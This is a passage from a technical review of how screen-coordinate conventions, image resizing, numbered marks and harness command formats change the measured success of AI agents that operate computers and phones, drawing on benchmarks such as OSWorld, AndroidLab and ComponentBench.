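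Errors from resizing are easy to mistake for poor aim because they grow with distance from the top left corner. The Save button at (1730, 52) is at about (1312, 39) in the shrunken image, so an uncorrected click lands 418 pixels too far left. A menu label at (40, 12) moves only to (30, 9), so the click probably still hits it. The model then seems able to click some things and not others, and its score drops without going to zero.

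Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names this mismatch as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. By default, the service shrinks oversized images without warning, though developers can now request an error instead. Oversized screenshots always produce an error with the current computer use tool. The limits vary by model. Shi and colleagues list 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, so that model receives it at full size. A harness with no rescaling code could therefore work with Opus 5.5 and fail with an older Claude model.

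Screenshots on some Macs can also have twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system, so a correct position in the screenshot has to be halved before the click. Padding, the blank space that software adds to bring an image up to a convenient size, causes smaller errors. *PixelOne* (2026), which tests recent open Qwen models, pads each screenshot to a multiple of 32 pixels, so a height of 1080 becomes 1088, and the models' grid covers the padded image. For a taskbar button at a height of 1060 pixels, the correct grid coordinate is 974. A harness that doesn't account for the padding would click at 1052, which is 8 pixels too high.

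Axis order matters when a model writes its point as a bare list. The usual order is x first, but Gemini puts y first. On the grid, the Save button is at x = 901 and y = 48, so Gemini writes [48, 901]. If this is read as x first, it becomes pixel (92, 973), near the bottom left corner of the screen instead of the top right. A target in the center would not reveal the mistake, because [500, 500] is the same in both orders.

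The last part of the convention is the text format. A harness may expect a pair in brackets, or a record with fields named x and y, and discard anything else. Shi and colleagues asked for fields named cx and cy, but Gemini 3.8 sometimes named them x and y, and Qwen3-VL sometimes put both numbers in the field meant for x. The researchers' software accepted these variants. It also recovered points from replies with broken punctuation, which made up 4 of 156 replies from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in one set of tests and 20 from Qwen3-VL. A strict parser would have scored these replies as failures to point.

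### Good answers that look like failures

Shi and colleagues found that image frame, scale and format each changed some scores by as much as an upgrade to a newer model. In the most striking case, Gemini 4 mixed two conventions when first asked for pixel coordinates. Of its 94 answers on whole images, 14 contained numbers above 1000, which can only be pixels, but most of the others used a 0 to 1000 scale. The researchers tried several ways of interpreting these answers, then repeated the test with a prompt that asked for the 0 to 1000 scale. The scores are the share of targets the model found.

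| How the researchers handled the coordinates | Architectural drawings | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|
| Read every answer as pixels | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Read every answer on the 0 to 1000 scale | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Read an answer as pixels if any number exceeded 1000 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Asked for the 0 to 1000 scale | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Every row used the same images and task, and the prompt in the last row differs by only two sentences. Someone who saw only the 0.02 would conclude that Gemini 4 can't give coordinates. No reading rule recovered all of the lost accuracy, probably because a number below 1000 can belong to either convention. Asking the model for the right scale worked much better.

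Resizing can affect most of a benchmark's items. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested 19 models, seven of them closed, and converted each answer back to the original image's coordinates before scoring it. For Claude Sonnet on ScreenSpot-Pro, 1,297 of the 1,581 items (82%) needed this conversion. Without it, a large share of those clicks would have missed even if the model had pointed accurately.

Developers can run into such problems even with a model maker's own tool. In *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Emile describes getting a click from OpenAI's computer-use service at x = 968, beyond the right edge of the browser window. The y coordinate was also wrong. Emile found nothing about this in the documentation, whose sample code passed the coordinates straight to the mouse. One forum post can't establish the cause, but a mismatch between two image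 sizes would produce this kind of error.

Open models get misjudged too. The startup General Agents published Showdown Clicks, a set of about 500 screenshots with instructions. In the company's chart, its own models score about 70% and 80%, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model (72 billion parameters) scores 20%. But when andersonbcdefg ran the smallest model in the same family (3 billion parameters), it scored 50%.

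The main difference was the prompt. General Agents had apparently adapted an official Qwen example that offers the model many actions, such as scrolling, dragging and typing. The blogger's prompt allowed only clicking, stated the image size, and asked for the point in an XML format, which worked much better than a plain pair of numbers in parentheses. On another benchmark, OSWorld-G, the same small model scored 43%, compared with a published 27%.

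This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the blogger does not report running the 72B model with the simpler prompt and had also adjusted the format to suit the small model. But if the 72B model points at least as well as the 3B one, which is likely, the original setup lowered its score by at least 30 points. Removing the other actions is fair in a test that only scores clicks. The 72B model seems to have scored low because the prompt asked for answers in a way that didn't suit it, not because a position it had already given was misread.

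Fan and colleagues set three conditions that a harness must meet before anyone uses it to compare models. It must accept actions in the model's native format. It must also use the model's coordinate convention, which for the open Qwen3-VL means reading a grid from 0 to 1000 and handling the resizing. Finally, it must reliably carry out each action and return the result. If any condition isn't met, they argue, the failures come from format rather than capability, and the comparison is unfair.

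That is a good standard, but the checks they describe mostly concern their training runs and would not detect a swapped axis. A single request with a dot at a known position away from the center, as in Shi and colleagues' test, would detect it.

### Which explanation fits which model

A lack of training best explains the poor coordinates from GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a less obvious case, because Google had trained it to point, yet Shi and colleagues found that it missed the single dot by 24 to 203 pixels. The model receives any image as about 258 tokens, roughly 16 by 16, so each token covered about 100 pixels in each direction of their test image, which is about the size of the errors. Ji and colleagues got similarly weak results from it, with 17.6% success on phones and 0.7% on desktops. Better parsing would not have helped much, because the model's coordinates were imprecise.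 Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 receive about 1,090 tokens per image.

Most newer models can output screen coordinates, but many do so only in the convention they learned. In the main experiments of Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 and the open models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000 even when the prompt asked for pixels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave coordinates in the pixels of its resized image, which were within 2.3 pixels of the dot after rescaling.

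*What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that such preferences come from training. In its experiments, models were asked which of nine cells in a picture contained an object, and only the prompt's description of the cells varied. On artificial images, scores were 15.8 points higher when the cells were described with coordinates from 0 to 1000 than when they were described in pixels. The paper connects this advantage with Qwen3-VL's training on that scale, and the advantage did not carry over to a model with different training. The difficulty was mainly in answering with coordinates, not in understanding them. When a model was given a pixel coordinate and asked what was there, it scored only 3.5 points below the paper's baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

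Some researchers now give different model families different coordinate instructions. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) uses coordinates on a grid from 0 to 1000, but switches to pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test on phone screenshots, gives Claude a frame of 705 by 1567 pixels, which keeps the longer side just within the standard limit of 1,568. It gives the open models GUI-Owl and UI-TARS the screenshot's real size, and all other models a 1000 by 1000 grid.

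Coordinates from the newest models can still be misread because some of these models don't use one convention consistently. Gemini 4 mixes scales when asked for pixels, and Gemini 3.8 can switch scales from one image to the next when its thinking mode is on. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is consistent as long as the image is within its size limits. For larger images, it sometimes gives coordinates in the resized frame and sometimes in the original, so Shi and colleagues had to check which frame put more of each answer's points on dark pixels and use that one. They conclude that models have become better at recognizing objects from one generation to the next, but not at reporting coordinates.

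Low coordinate scores for recent closed models are therefore somewhat suspect. In *GPTNT*, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 4.5% with coordinates, although GPT-5.4 could place a point to within 1.4 pixels. GPT-5.2 may have been much worse, since it is an older model and clicking in a game is harder than finding a dot. But a mismatched coordinate convention could also produce such a low score, and checking for one is much easier than explaining such a large improvement between two minor versions.

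## How much does the interface change a model's measured success?

Marks can raise a model's score a lot, lower it somewhat, or make almost no difference. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing coordinates with marks raised one closed model's success rate by 29.6 percentage points and lowered another's by 6.8, on the same tasks and in the same harness. Interface changes that don't involve marks can move scores even more. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed only the commands models used to click and type, and one model's score rose by more than 50 points while another's fell by more than 50.

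### Marks against screenshots in OSWorld

Most of the scores quoted for marks on the desktop come from a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues ran several models on OSWorld's 369 tasks with each of the four input formats. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. People who didn't know the software completed 72.36%.

| Model | Text only | Screenshot only | Screenshot and text | Marks and text |
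|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text only) | 12.24 | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4o | 11.36 | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |
| Gemini Pro Vision (Gemini Pro for text only) | 2.37 | 5.80 | 3.48 | 1.06 |
| CogAgent (open) | not run | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

Compared with a plain screenshot, marks more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4V completed 24 more tasks (6.5 points), Claude about 16 more, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about nine more. GPT-4o's score barely changed, falling by fewer than two tasks, while the older Gemini Pro Vision completed about 17 fewer.

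These gains can't be credited to the marks alone, because only the marked screenshot came with a text list naming the elements. GPT-4 completed 12.24% of the tasks from text alone, slightly more than GPT-4V did with marks, so GPT-4V's whole gain could have come from reading the element names. Xie and colleagues didn't test marks without the list, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

A closer comparison is between marks and a screenshot with accessibility tree text, since both give the model an image and a list of elements. GPT-4V scored 12.17% with positions in the list and 11.77% with marks. Xie and colleagues found this decline surprising and suggest that desktop screens have so many elements, such as spreadsheet cells, that the marks add more noise than help. They also note that some tasks require clicks at exact positions that have no mark.

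The difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about one and a half of the 369 tasks. A score of 12% on that many tasks has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the decline may be due to chance. GPT-4V's results by type of software don't fit the explanation either, because it did slightly better with marks on office programs, which include the spreadsheet (8.55% against 6.99%).

GPT-4o would have been a better example because its success rate fell from 11.21% to 4.59% with marks, a loss of about 24 tasks, and it did worse in every group of programs. Clutter may well have caused the drop, but it is unclear why Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus improved with marks on the same screens.

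Xie and colleagues also shrank the screenshots to see how much detail the models needed. With plain screenshots, GPT-4V did better the larger the image was. With marks, it did better at 768 by 432 pixels than at higher or lower resolutions. This is weak evidence that marks make a model less dependent on fine detail, because the test used only a tenth of the tasks, so a single task could change the score by almost 3 points. Without marks, GPT-4V also had to give coordinates for the full-size screen while looking at a smaller picture, so some of its misses may have been scaling errors.

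### Text against marks on phones

*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested marks and text separately on 138 tasks in nine Android apps, such as setting an alarm or sorting songs by length. In one mode, the model got a compressed version of the XML text that Android provides to describe the screen's element structure. In the other, it got a screenshot with numbered marks instead. The marked elements matched those in the text, so the model had the same targets in both modes.

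They also tried each mode with ReAct, a prompting style in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| Model | Text | Marks | Text with ReAct | Marks with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 23 | 43 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 12 | 15 | not run | not run |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o completed eight more tasks with marks than with text. The difference was three tasks for each of the two Gemini models, with one doing better with marks and the other with text. ReAct helped GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they worked from text but hardly affected them when they worked from marks. As a result, GPT-4o's advantage with marks disappeared, and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed almost twice as many tasks from text. Someone who tested only the basic prompt would conclude that the choice between text and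 marks matters little for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Xu and colleagues compared marks with coordinates in an open model, CogVLM2, but not in the closed models. They trained one version on screenshots with marks, and trained another on the same data without marks to give the target's box as coordinates. The version with marks completed 16 tasks, and the version with coordinates completed 8. Before training, CogVLM2 had completed one task with marks. So marks can also help an open model that has trained on both the marks and the apps, but one training run of each version is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

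*Mobile-Env* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), another Android benchmark, tested models on 74 tasks in real apps, and they did far better with text than with marked screenshots. In the version of the paper that covers models from 2024, GPT-4 completed 43.24% of tasks from a simplified text description of the screen, while GPT-4V completed 3.04% from marked screenshots. Claude 3 Opus was tested both ways and completed 32.43% from text and 2.70% from marked screenshots.

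Part of this gap came from how the models wrote their answers. When given screenshots, GPT-4V wrote reasoning but no action in about 26% of its replies, and Claude did so in about 11%, which left the harness with nothing to carry out. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models had trouble understanding icons and text in the screenshots, which the text description spelled out. Missing actions alone probably don't explain a difference this large, but they make the results a poor measure of how much worse marks are than text. In AndroidLab, Claude 3 Opus completed 13% of the tasks with marks.

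On 40 Mobile-Env tasks in an app of how-to articles, GPT-4V completed 10% (about four tasks) with marks and 3% (about one) with coordinates. Removing the two worked examples from the prompt lowered its score with marks to 5%. That is a drop of only about two tasks, but it is almost as large as the difference between marks and coordinates.

### The same tasks through four interfaces

Models had become much better at pointing by August 2026, when Guan and colleagues published ComponentBench. They wanted tasks that need more than one click but are short enough that people could see what went wrong. They made 2,910 tasks, 30 for each of 97 common parts of web pages, such as date pickers, sliders and menus. In one task, the page has three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts, and the agent has to set two filters in the Invoices table and press that table's Apply button. Software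 then checks that the right filters are in force and that the other tables haven't changed.

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions, and the coding agent Claude Code built the pages. A person then carried out every task twice, and the researchers fixed the ones that didn't work. The person needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task.

The agents worked through four interfaces:

- **Tree text:** a screenshot and the accessibility tree as text. The model names an element by its ID.
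- **Marks:** a screenshot with numbered boxes and no tree text. The model names an element by its number.
- **Coordinates:** a plain screenshot. The model gives a point.
- **Browser-Use:** a separate open-source framework that provides screenshots and a text version of the page's structure.

The tree text, marks and coordinates conditions used the same harness, with a limit of 20 steps and one action per step. Browser-Use allowed up to four actions per step, so an agent could take up to 80 actions in 20 steps. Its scores show what a model can do with more help, but they don't isolate the effect of the interface. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and the last column gives the difference between the marks and coordinates scores.

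| Model | Browser-Use | Tree text | Marks | Coordinates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.0 | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.4 | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 78.8 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.2 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.8 | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | −6.8 |

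They also ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate screens, in its native coordinate-based interface. It completed 12.6% of the tasks and ran out of steps on 87%.

GPT-5 mini lost 34.2 points when it went from tree text to coordinates. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 4.2 and completed 85.4% of the tasks using coordinates, so a closed model can now do well on a web page without marks. Marks lowered the scores of both GPT-5.4 (95% confidence interval for the loss: 5.3 to 8.3 points) and GPT-5.4 mini (1.0 to 3.9 points). Both intervals exclude zero, so chance in the selection of tasks is unlikely to explain the losses.

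The interface also changes how the models compare. GPT-5 mini scores 78.5% with marks, about level with GPT-5.4's 77.0%, but it is 34.9 points behind GPT-5.4 with coordinates.

A harness that misread coordinates, as may have happened to GPT-5.2 in GPTNT, seems a less likely cause of GPT-5 mini's low score with them here. The harness used pixels for the GPT models and a scale from 0 to 1000 for Gemini and Qwen. If the scale had been wrong, GPT-5 mini would probably have succeeded at far fewer than half of its tasks. One of its failed runs looks more like imprecise aim. The model tried to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another, picked up "Admin" from the row above, and never put it back.

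Guan and colleagues warn that their setup may have lowered the GPT models' scores, because they used OpenAI's general chat service instead of its native computer-use tool and the screenshots didn't show the mouse pointer. A better setup for pointing would raise the coordinate scores, so it would probably shrink GPT-5 mini's gain from marks and increase GPT-5.4's loss from them.

### More steps favor coordinates

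ComponentBench also records how many steps each agent took compared with the person. These counts show how marks and coordinates would have compared under a tighter step limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed within a given number of steps.

| Steps allowed | GPT-5.4 mini, marks | GPT-5.4 mini, coordinates | GPT-5.4, marks | GPT-5.4, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
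| Same as the person | 64.0 | 60.2 | 49.6 | 48.1 |
| Twice as many | 70.6 | 68.9 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Three times as many | 72.2 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Five times as many | 73.5 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| 20 steps | 74.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 83.8 |

If the agents had been allowed only as many steps as the person took, both models would have done better with marks. Coordinates did better overall only because of tasks where the agent needed more steps than the person took. This is probably because an agent that misses with coordinates can look at the new screenshot and try a slightly different point. With marks, more attempts don't help if the element it needs has no number.

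The value of retries is even clearer with GPT-5 mini. Within the number of steps the person needed, it completed 63.2% of the tasks with marks and 19.0% with coordinates, a gap of 44 points. By the end of the 20 steps, the gap had narrowed to 30 points. Its successes with coordinates took, on average, 3.6 times as many steps as the person needed. The step limit therefore partly affects how much marks appear to help.

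### Changing the commands without using marks

ComponentBench has only one version of the coordinate interface. Zhao and colleagues tested how much it matters which version an evaluator picks. They ran eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks and varied five parts of the harness: the action interface, the format of the reply, the record of earlier steps, the number of screenshots and their resolution. None of their action interfaces uses marks. In all three, the model clicks by giving a position:

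- **Primitive:** separate commands for clicking, dragging, typing and so on. A click takes *x* and *y* as two whole numbers, in pixels of the screenshot.
- **Unified:** one command called "computer_use", with the type of action as a setting. A click takes a pair of numbers on a grid from 0 to 999.
- **Code:** a short Python program that moves the mouse, with positions in pixels.

The model could write these commands in three formats: through its service's tool-calling feature, as lines of Python, or as JSON, a common format for structured data. The researchers combined these nine possibilities with seven ways of presenting earlier steps and two screenshot resolutions, for a total of 3 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 126 harnesses.

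Two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash Next, swapped rank when the evaluator changed the interface (the set of commands a model can use). With the unified interface, Qwen scored 81.64 out of 100 and Kimi 32.72. With the primitive interface and everything else unchanged, Qwen scored 28.90 and Kimi 87.66. Over 18 pairs of harnesses that differed only in this respect, the primitive interface raised Kimi's score by 38.52 points on average and lowered Qwen's by 34.48.

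In one task, Qwen had to insert a sound file into a presentation. It succeeded with the unified interface. With the primitive interface, it wrote its first click as x=[780], y=[126]. The harness rejected the reply because the rules didn't allow brackets, then sent the same request again with no description of the error. After three rejected replies, the harness ended the task with a score of zero, before Qwen had clicked anything.

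Rejected replies account for only part of Qwen's loss. They ended 2 of its 55 tasks with the unified interface and 20 with the primitive one. The number of tasks that used up all 50 allowed replies also rose, from 2 to 16. In those tasks, the harness accepted Qwen's commands, but the commands didn't complete the task. The change from a grid to pixels may be one cause. If Qwen3.8 kept using a 0 to 1000 scale when asked for pixels, as Qwen3-VL did in Shi and colleagues' tests, many of its clicks would have landed in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues changed the command format and the coordinate scale together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

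Many of these losses are what METR would call spurious failures. Over all 126 harnesses, 34.38% of Kimi K3's attempts ended because it didn't produce a valid reply in three tries. For another open model, Qwen3.5 397B, the figure was 82.75% with the primitive interface and 18.55% with the unified one. These rates are very weak evidence about whether the models can use a computer.

Telling the model what it did wrong fixes most of the invalid replies. When Zhao and colleagues added the error message to the next request, Qwen3.8 Flash Next gave a valid reply within the limit of three in 98.70% of cases. It then inserted the sound file. But the team compared scores with and without the messages in only three harnesses, where they found gains of 1.46 to 4.40 points. All three used the unified interface, where Qwen already had few format errors, so it is unclear how much of the loss of more than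 50 points the messages would recover.

### Variation across 126 harnesses

To sum up a model's results over all the harnesses, Zhao and colleagues propose the Harness Index (HI). For each task, they take the model's scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₂₆, each from 0 to 100, and compute:

HI = 100 − √( average of (100 − *s*ₕ)² )

A model's HI on a task is 100 − √((100 − μ)² + σ²), where μ is the mean of its scores across harnesses and σ is their standard deviation. The overall HI is the average over the 55 tasks. If a model scores 50 on a task in every harness, its HI for that task is 50. If it scores 100 in half of the harnesses and 0 in the other half, the mean is still 50, but the HI is 100 − √(50² + 50²), or about 29.

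| Model | Mean | HI | Worst harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.31 | 73.62 | 57.99 | 94.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.58 | 57.28 | 14.29 | 94.07 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next (open) | 72.89 | 52.39 | 9.09 | 92.36 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (open) | 67.99 | 46.60 | 10.91 | 90.71 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash (open) | 62.87 | 43.73 | 24.35 | 88.91 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 58.27 | 38.17 | 3.77 | 95.87 |
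| Qwen3.5 397B (open) | 24.62 | 14.48 | 1.82 | 81.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 20.45 | 12.31 | 0.00 | 56.00 |

In their best harnesses, six of the eight models score between 88 and 96. Kimi K3 has the top score, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra is less than the value of one task, and the best of 126 results is partly luck. Still, the best scores suggest that these models are much closer in ability than their averages do. GPT-6 Astra stands out mainly because it scores well in almost every harness. In the middle 80% of its harnesses, it scored between 84 and 94. Claude Fable 5 ranged from 52 to 88, so closed models don't always produce stable results.

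HI depends partly on the mean because, when a task can only succeed or fail, the share of harnesses in which the model succeeds fixes both the mean and the spread. Given its mean, Kimi K3 couldn't have an HI below 35.4, and its HI is 38.17. So for most tasks, it succeeded in some harnesses and failed in others, rather than failing mainly on a set of tasks that were too hard for it.

The action interface had the largest average effect for six of the eight models, but other settings could matter almost as much. Changing the reply format moved Kimi K3's score by 21 points on average. The format's effect also depended on the interface. When Qwen3.8 Flash Next wrote its actions as Python instead of using tool calls, its score fell by 2 points with the unified interface and rose by 15 with the primitive one.

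All eight models did worse when the harness replaced the full text of earlier steps with short descriptions and provided only the current screenshot. The losses ran from 7 points for Qwen3.5 397B to 24 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, and even GPT-6 Astra lost 11. Adding screenshots helped at first, but going from five to ten changed no model's average by more than 2 points. Lower resolution helped Qwen3.8 Flash Next but hurt DeepSeek.

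Training can raise a model's scores in many harnesses at once, yet those scores can still depend on the harness. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3.8 model on about 300,000 steps, a tenth of them collected with all 126 harnesses. Its mean score rose from 63.19 to 68.30, and it improved in 95 of the 126. But the gap between its scores with the best and worst action interfaces shrank only from 25 points to 23. They suggest that the small share of varied data caused the improvement, but they didn't train a comparison model without it.

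These results make experiments that compare marks with coordinates harder to interpret. GPT-5 mini's gain of 29.6 points in ComponentBench is smaller than the differences that Kimi and Qwen showed between two ways of giving coordinates. If an evaluator chooses a coordinate format that a model handles badly, marks will seem to help that model a lot, even though a different coordinate format might have helped just as much.

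### Pointing skill

In ComponentBench, GPT-5 mini gained the most from marks after having the lowest coordinate score of the six models in the table, while GPT-5.4 lost the most despite having one of the highest. Guan and colleagues conclude that marks help weaker models but can slightly harm models that already point well, because they add clutter and the extra step of looking up a number.

Models that score low with coordinates generally gain more from marks, but Qwen3-VL is an exception. It was almost as weak as GPT-5 mini with coordinates (50.5% against 48.9%), yet marks raised its score by only 3.9 points. It completed 77.0% of the tasks with tree text, so its trouble seems to have been with the marks rather than the tasks. A model gains from marks only if it is bad at pointing but good at matching a number to the element beside it, as GPT-4V was in 2023. Part of the overall pattern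 is also arithmetic, because a low coordinate score leaves more room for a gain.

### Text supplied with the marks

OSWorld provided a text list with its marks, but AndroidLab and ComponentBench didn't. ComponentBench's comparison of tree text and marks suggests how much such text helps, since the model got a screenshot and named elements by ID in both conditions. With marks alone, the five closed models scored 2.5 to 4.6 points lower than with tree text, and Qwen3-VL scored 22.6 points lower.

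For recent closed models, then, the text adds little on ordinary web pages, though it mattered far more to GPT-4V in the OmniParser experiment. Adding a legend today may barely change closed models' scores while raising an open model's by a lot. But the tree may also list elements that the software didn't mark, in which case part of the difference comes from missing marks rather than missing text.

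### Type of screen

Success rates also differ widely between kinds of controls, which a benchmark-wide average doesn't show. Guan and colleagues report the following rates for the three easiest and five hardest groups, averaged over six models.

| Kind of control | Tree text | Marks | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, links, tabs and other navigation | 96.1 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Dialogs and pop-ups | 91.0 | 88.6 | 80.7 |
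| Checkboxes, switches and ratings | 85.7 | 83.3 | 79.0 |
| Dates and times | 76.2 | 65.8 | 59.4 |
| Text and code editors | 67.8 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| Panels that open, scroll or resize | 76.0 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Sliders, color pickers and other fine adjustments | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Dragging and dropping | 72.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 |

Agents score 4 to 8 points higher with marks than with coordinates on buttons, dialogs, checkboxes and dates, where clicking the middle of a box is usually enough. On dragging, they score 25.6 points lower with marks. Only 120 of the 2,910 tasks involve dragging, so this lowers the overall score by about one point. The same models could do much worse with marks than with coordinates on a benchmark with many dragging tasks, such as one on video editing or diagrams. Dragging doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4's overall loss of 6.8 points with marks, because failing all 120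 dragging tasks would lower its score by only 4.1 points.

The gap between interfaces widens on harder tasks. On the ComponentBench tasks that Guan and colleagues expected to be easiest, the six models averaged 85.9% with marks and 83.0% with coordinates. On those expected to be hardest, they averaged 59.4% and 49.5%. Guan and colleagues also built a separate set of 912 hard tasks, which they ran with Browser-Use and with coordinates. The difference between those two interfaces was 23.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 9.8 on the original tasks. A model that scores about the same with different interfaces on easy tasks may not do so on harder ones.

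One reason is that pointing works less well on busy pages. A medium amount of surrounding clutter lowered the average coordinate score by 14.3 points but the tree text score by only 0.2. Tight spacing lowered them by 13.6 and 4.5 points. GPT-5.4, which points well, did better with coordinates than with tree text on pages without clutter (86.1% against 81.6%), but worse on pages with medium clutter (72.6% against 82.3%).

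The phone results also vary by app. In AndroidLab's map app, GPT-4o completed 5 of 15 tasks with text and 2 with marks, while Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 4 with text and none with marks. In the phone's settings, which consist mostly of labeled rows and switches, each model completed three more of the 23 tasks with marks than with text. Xu and colleagues tested too few tasks per app for these differences to prove much, but both models show the same pattern.

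## When do marks fail?

The worst failure happens when the element a model needs has no mark, because the model has no correct number to choose and retrying doesn't help. Marks also fail when the model picks the wrong number or makes one up, when numbers crowd the screen, when an action needs an exact point, and when the data behind the marks is wrong.

### Targets without a mark

Coverage is the share of needed targets that have a usable mark. Let *c* be the coverage, and let *s* be the share of marked targets for which the model picks the right number. Then:

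P(correct click) ≤ *c* × *s*

The product is an upper limit because the harness clicks the middle of the box, which can miss the target if the box is badly drawn. If *c* and *s* are both 95%, at most 90.25% of clicks succeed. A task that needs ten clicks then succeeds at most about 36% of the time (0.9025¹⁰ ≈ 0.36), assuming failures are independent and the model gets one try at each click.

Retries improve only one of the two factors, *s*, because a model that picks the wrong number can look at the next screenshot and choose again. If it gets a second try at each click and is again right 95% of the time, *s* rises to 99.75% and the success rate for the whole task to about 58%. Even a model that never picked a wrong number would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), because some of its targets would have no mark. To do better, it would need another way to reach them, such as a keyboard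 shortcut. Missing marks probably also cluster in certain programs, so an overall coverage of 95% could hide a program in which the agent can do almost nothing.

In their original experiments on photographs, Yang and colleagues measured how much imperfect regions lowered GPT-4V's score. They replaced the outlines from the segmentation model MaskDINO with the dataset's own correct outlines, so GPT-4V only had to choose among them. Its score rose from 75.6 to 90.1, and they found that most of the remaining failures came from ambiguous or incorrect annotations in the dataset.

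The score is the average overlap between the chosen region and the correct one (shared area divided by combined area), so both rough outlines and missing regions lower it. A region with 80% overlap scores only 0.8, though a click at its center would almost certainly hit the object. The gain of 14.5 points therefore probably overstates how much perfect regions would help an agent that only has to click.

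For screens, Lu and colleagues used ScreenSpot to compare Grounding DINO, a general-purpose object detector, with the detector they had trained on web pages for OmniParser. In both cases, GPT-4V chose among the marks using text descriptions as well. The table gives the percentage of correct clicks.

| Target | Grounding DINO | Detector trained on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.8 | 93.9 |
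| Phone, icons | 53.7 | 57.0 |
| Desktop, text | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Desktop, icons | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| Web, text | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| Web, icons | 45.1 | 51.0 |
| Average | 68.7 | 73.0 |

The trained detector made little difference for text, which the OCR program finds either way. It helped with icons, especially on desktops, where the gain was almost 19 points, but GPT-4V still missed between 36% and 49% of the icons. Without marks, it averaged only 16.2% over all targets, so incomplete marks were far better for this model than none.

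These results also allow a rough estimate of OmniParser's coverage on ScreenSpot. In the separate test of 112 tasks in which every target had a mark, GPT-4V chose correctly 93.8% of the time with descriptions. If it chose equally well on ScreenSpot, coverage was about 78% (0.730 / 0.938), so about 22% of the targets had no usable mark. The true figure was probably lower, because Lu and colleagues wrote the 112 instructions for boxes already on the screen, and ScreenSpot's instructions may be harder to match to a number.

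Another way to raise coverage is to combine sources. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate Windows, offers several sets of marks. One comes from Windows' accessibility tree, called the UIA tree. Others combine OCR with separate detectors for icons and images, and one of these adds a parser for web pages. OmniParser supplies another set. Each source has gaps. OCR can't find an icon that has no text, a web page parser works only in the browser, and the UIA tree depends on what each program's developers put into it. Combining sources fills some of these gaps, but it also produces more duplicates to remove and more marks for the model to sort through.

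### Wrong and invented numbers

The best evidence on how models misuse marks comes from the early 2024 experiments with SeeAct. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of finding the element that GPT-4V had described:

- **Element attributes:** GPT-4V states the element's type and exact text, and software searches the page for a match.
- **Image marks:** GPT-4V picks a numbered box on the screenshot.
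- **Text choices:** GPT-4V answers a multiple-choice question that lists elements by their HTML text.
- **Human grounding:** a person reads the description and identifies the element.

For the image marks and the text choices, GPT-4V chose from groups of 17 elements, drawn from the 50 that SeeAct's smaller ranking model had picked. The researchers tested each method on 30 tasks from each of three parts of the Mind2Web dataset. The cross-task part has new tasks on websites from the training data, the cross-website part has new websites, and the cross-domain part has new subject areas. The table gives the percentage of successful steps, meaning those where both the element and the operation are right.

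| Method | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Image marks | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Text choices | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Human grounding | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

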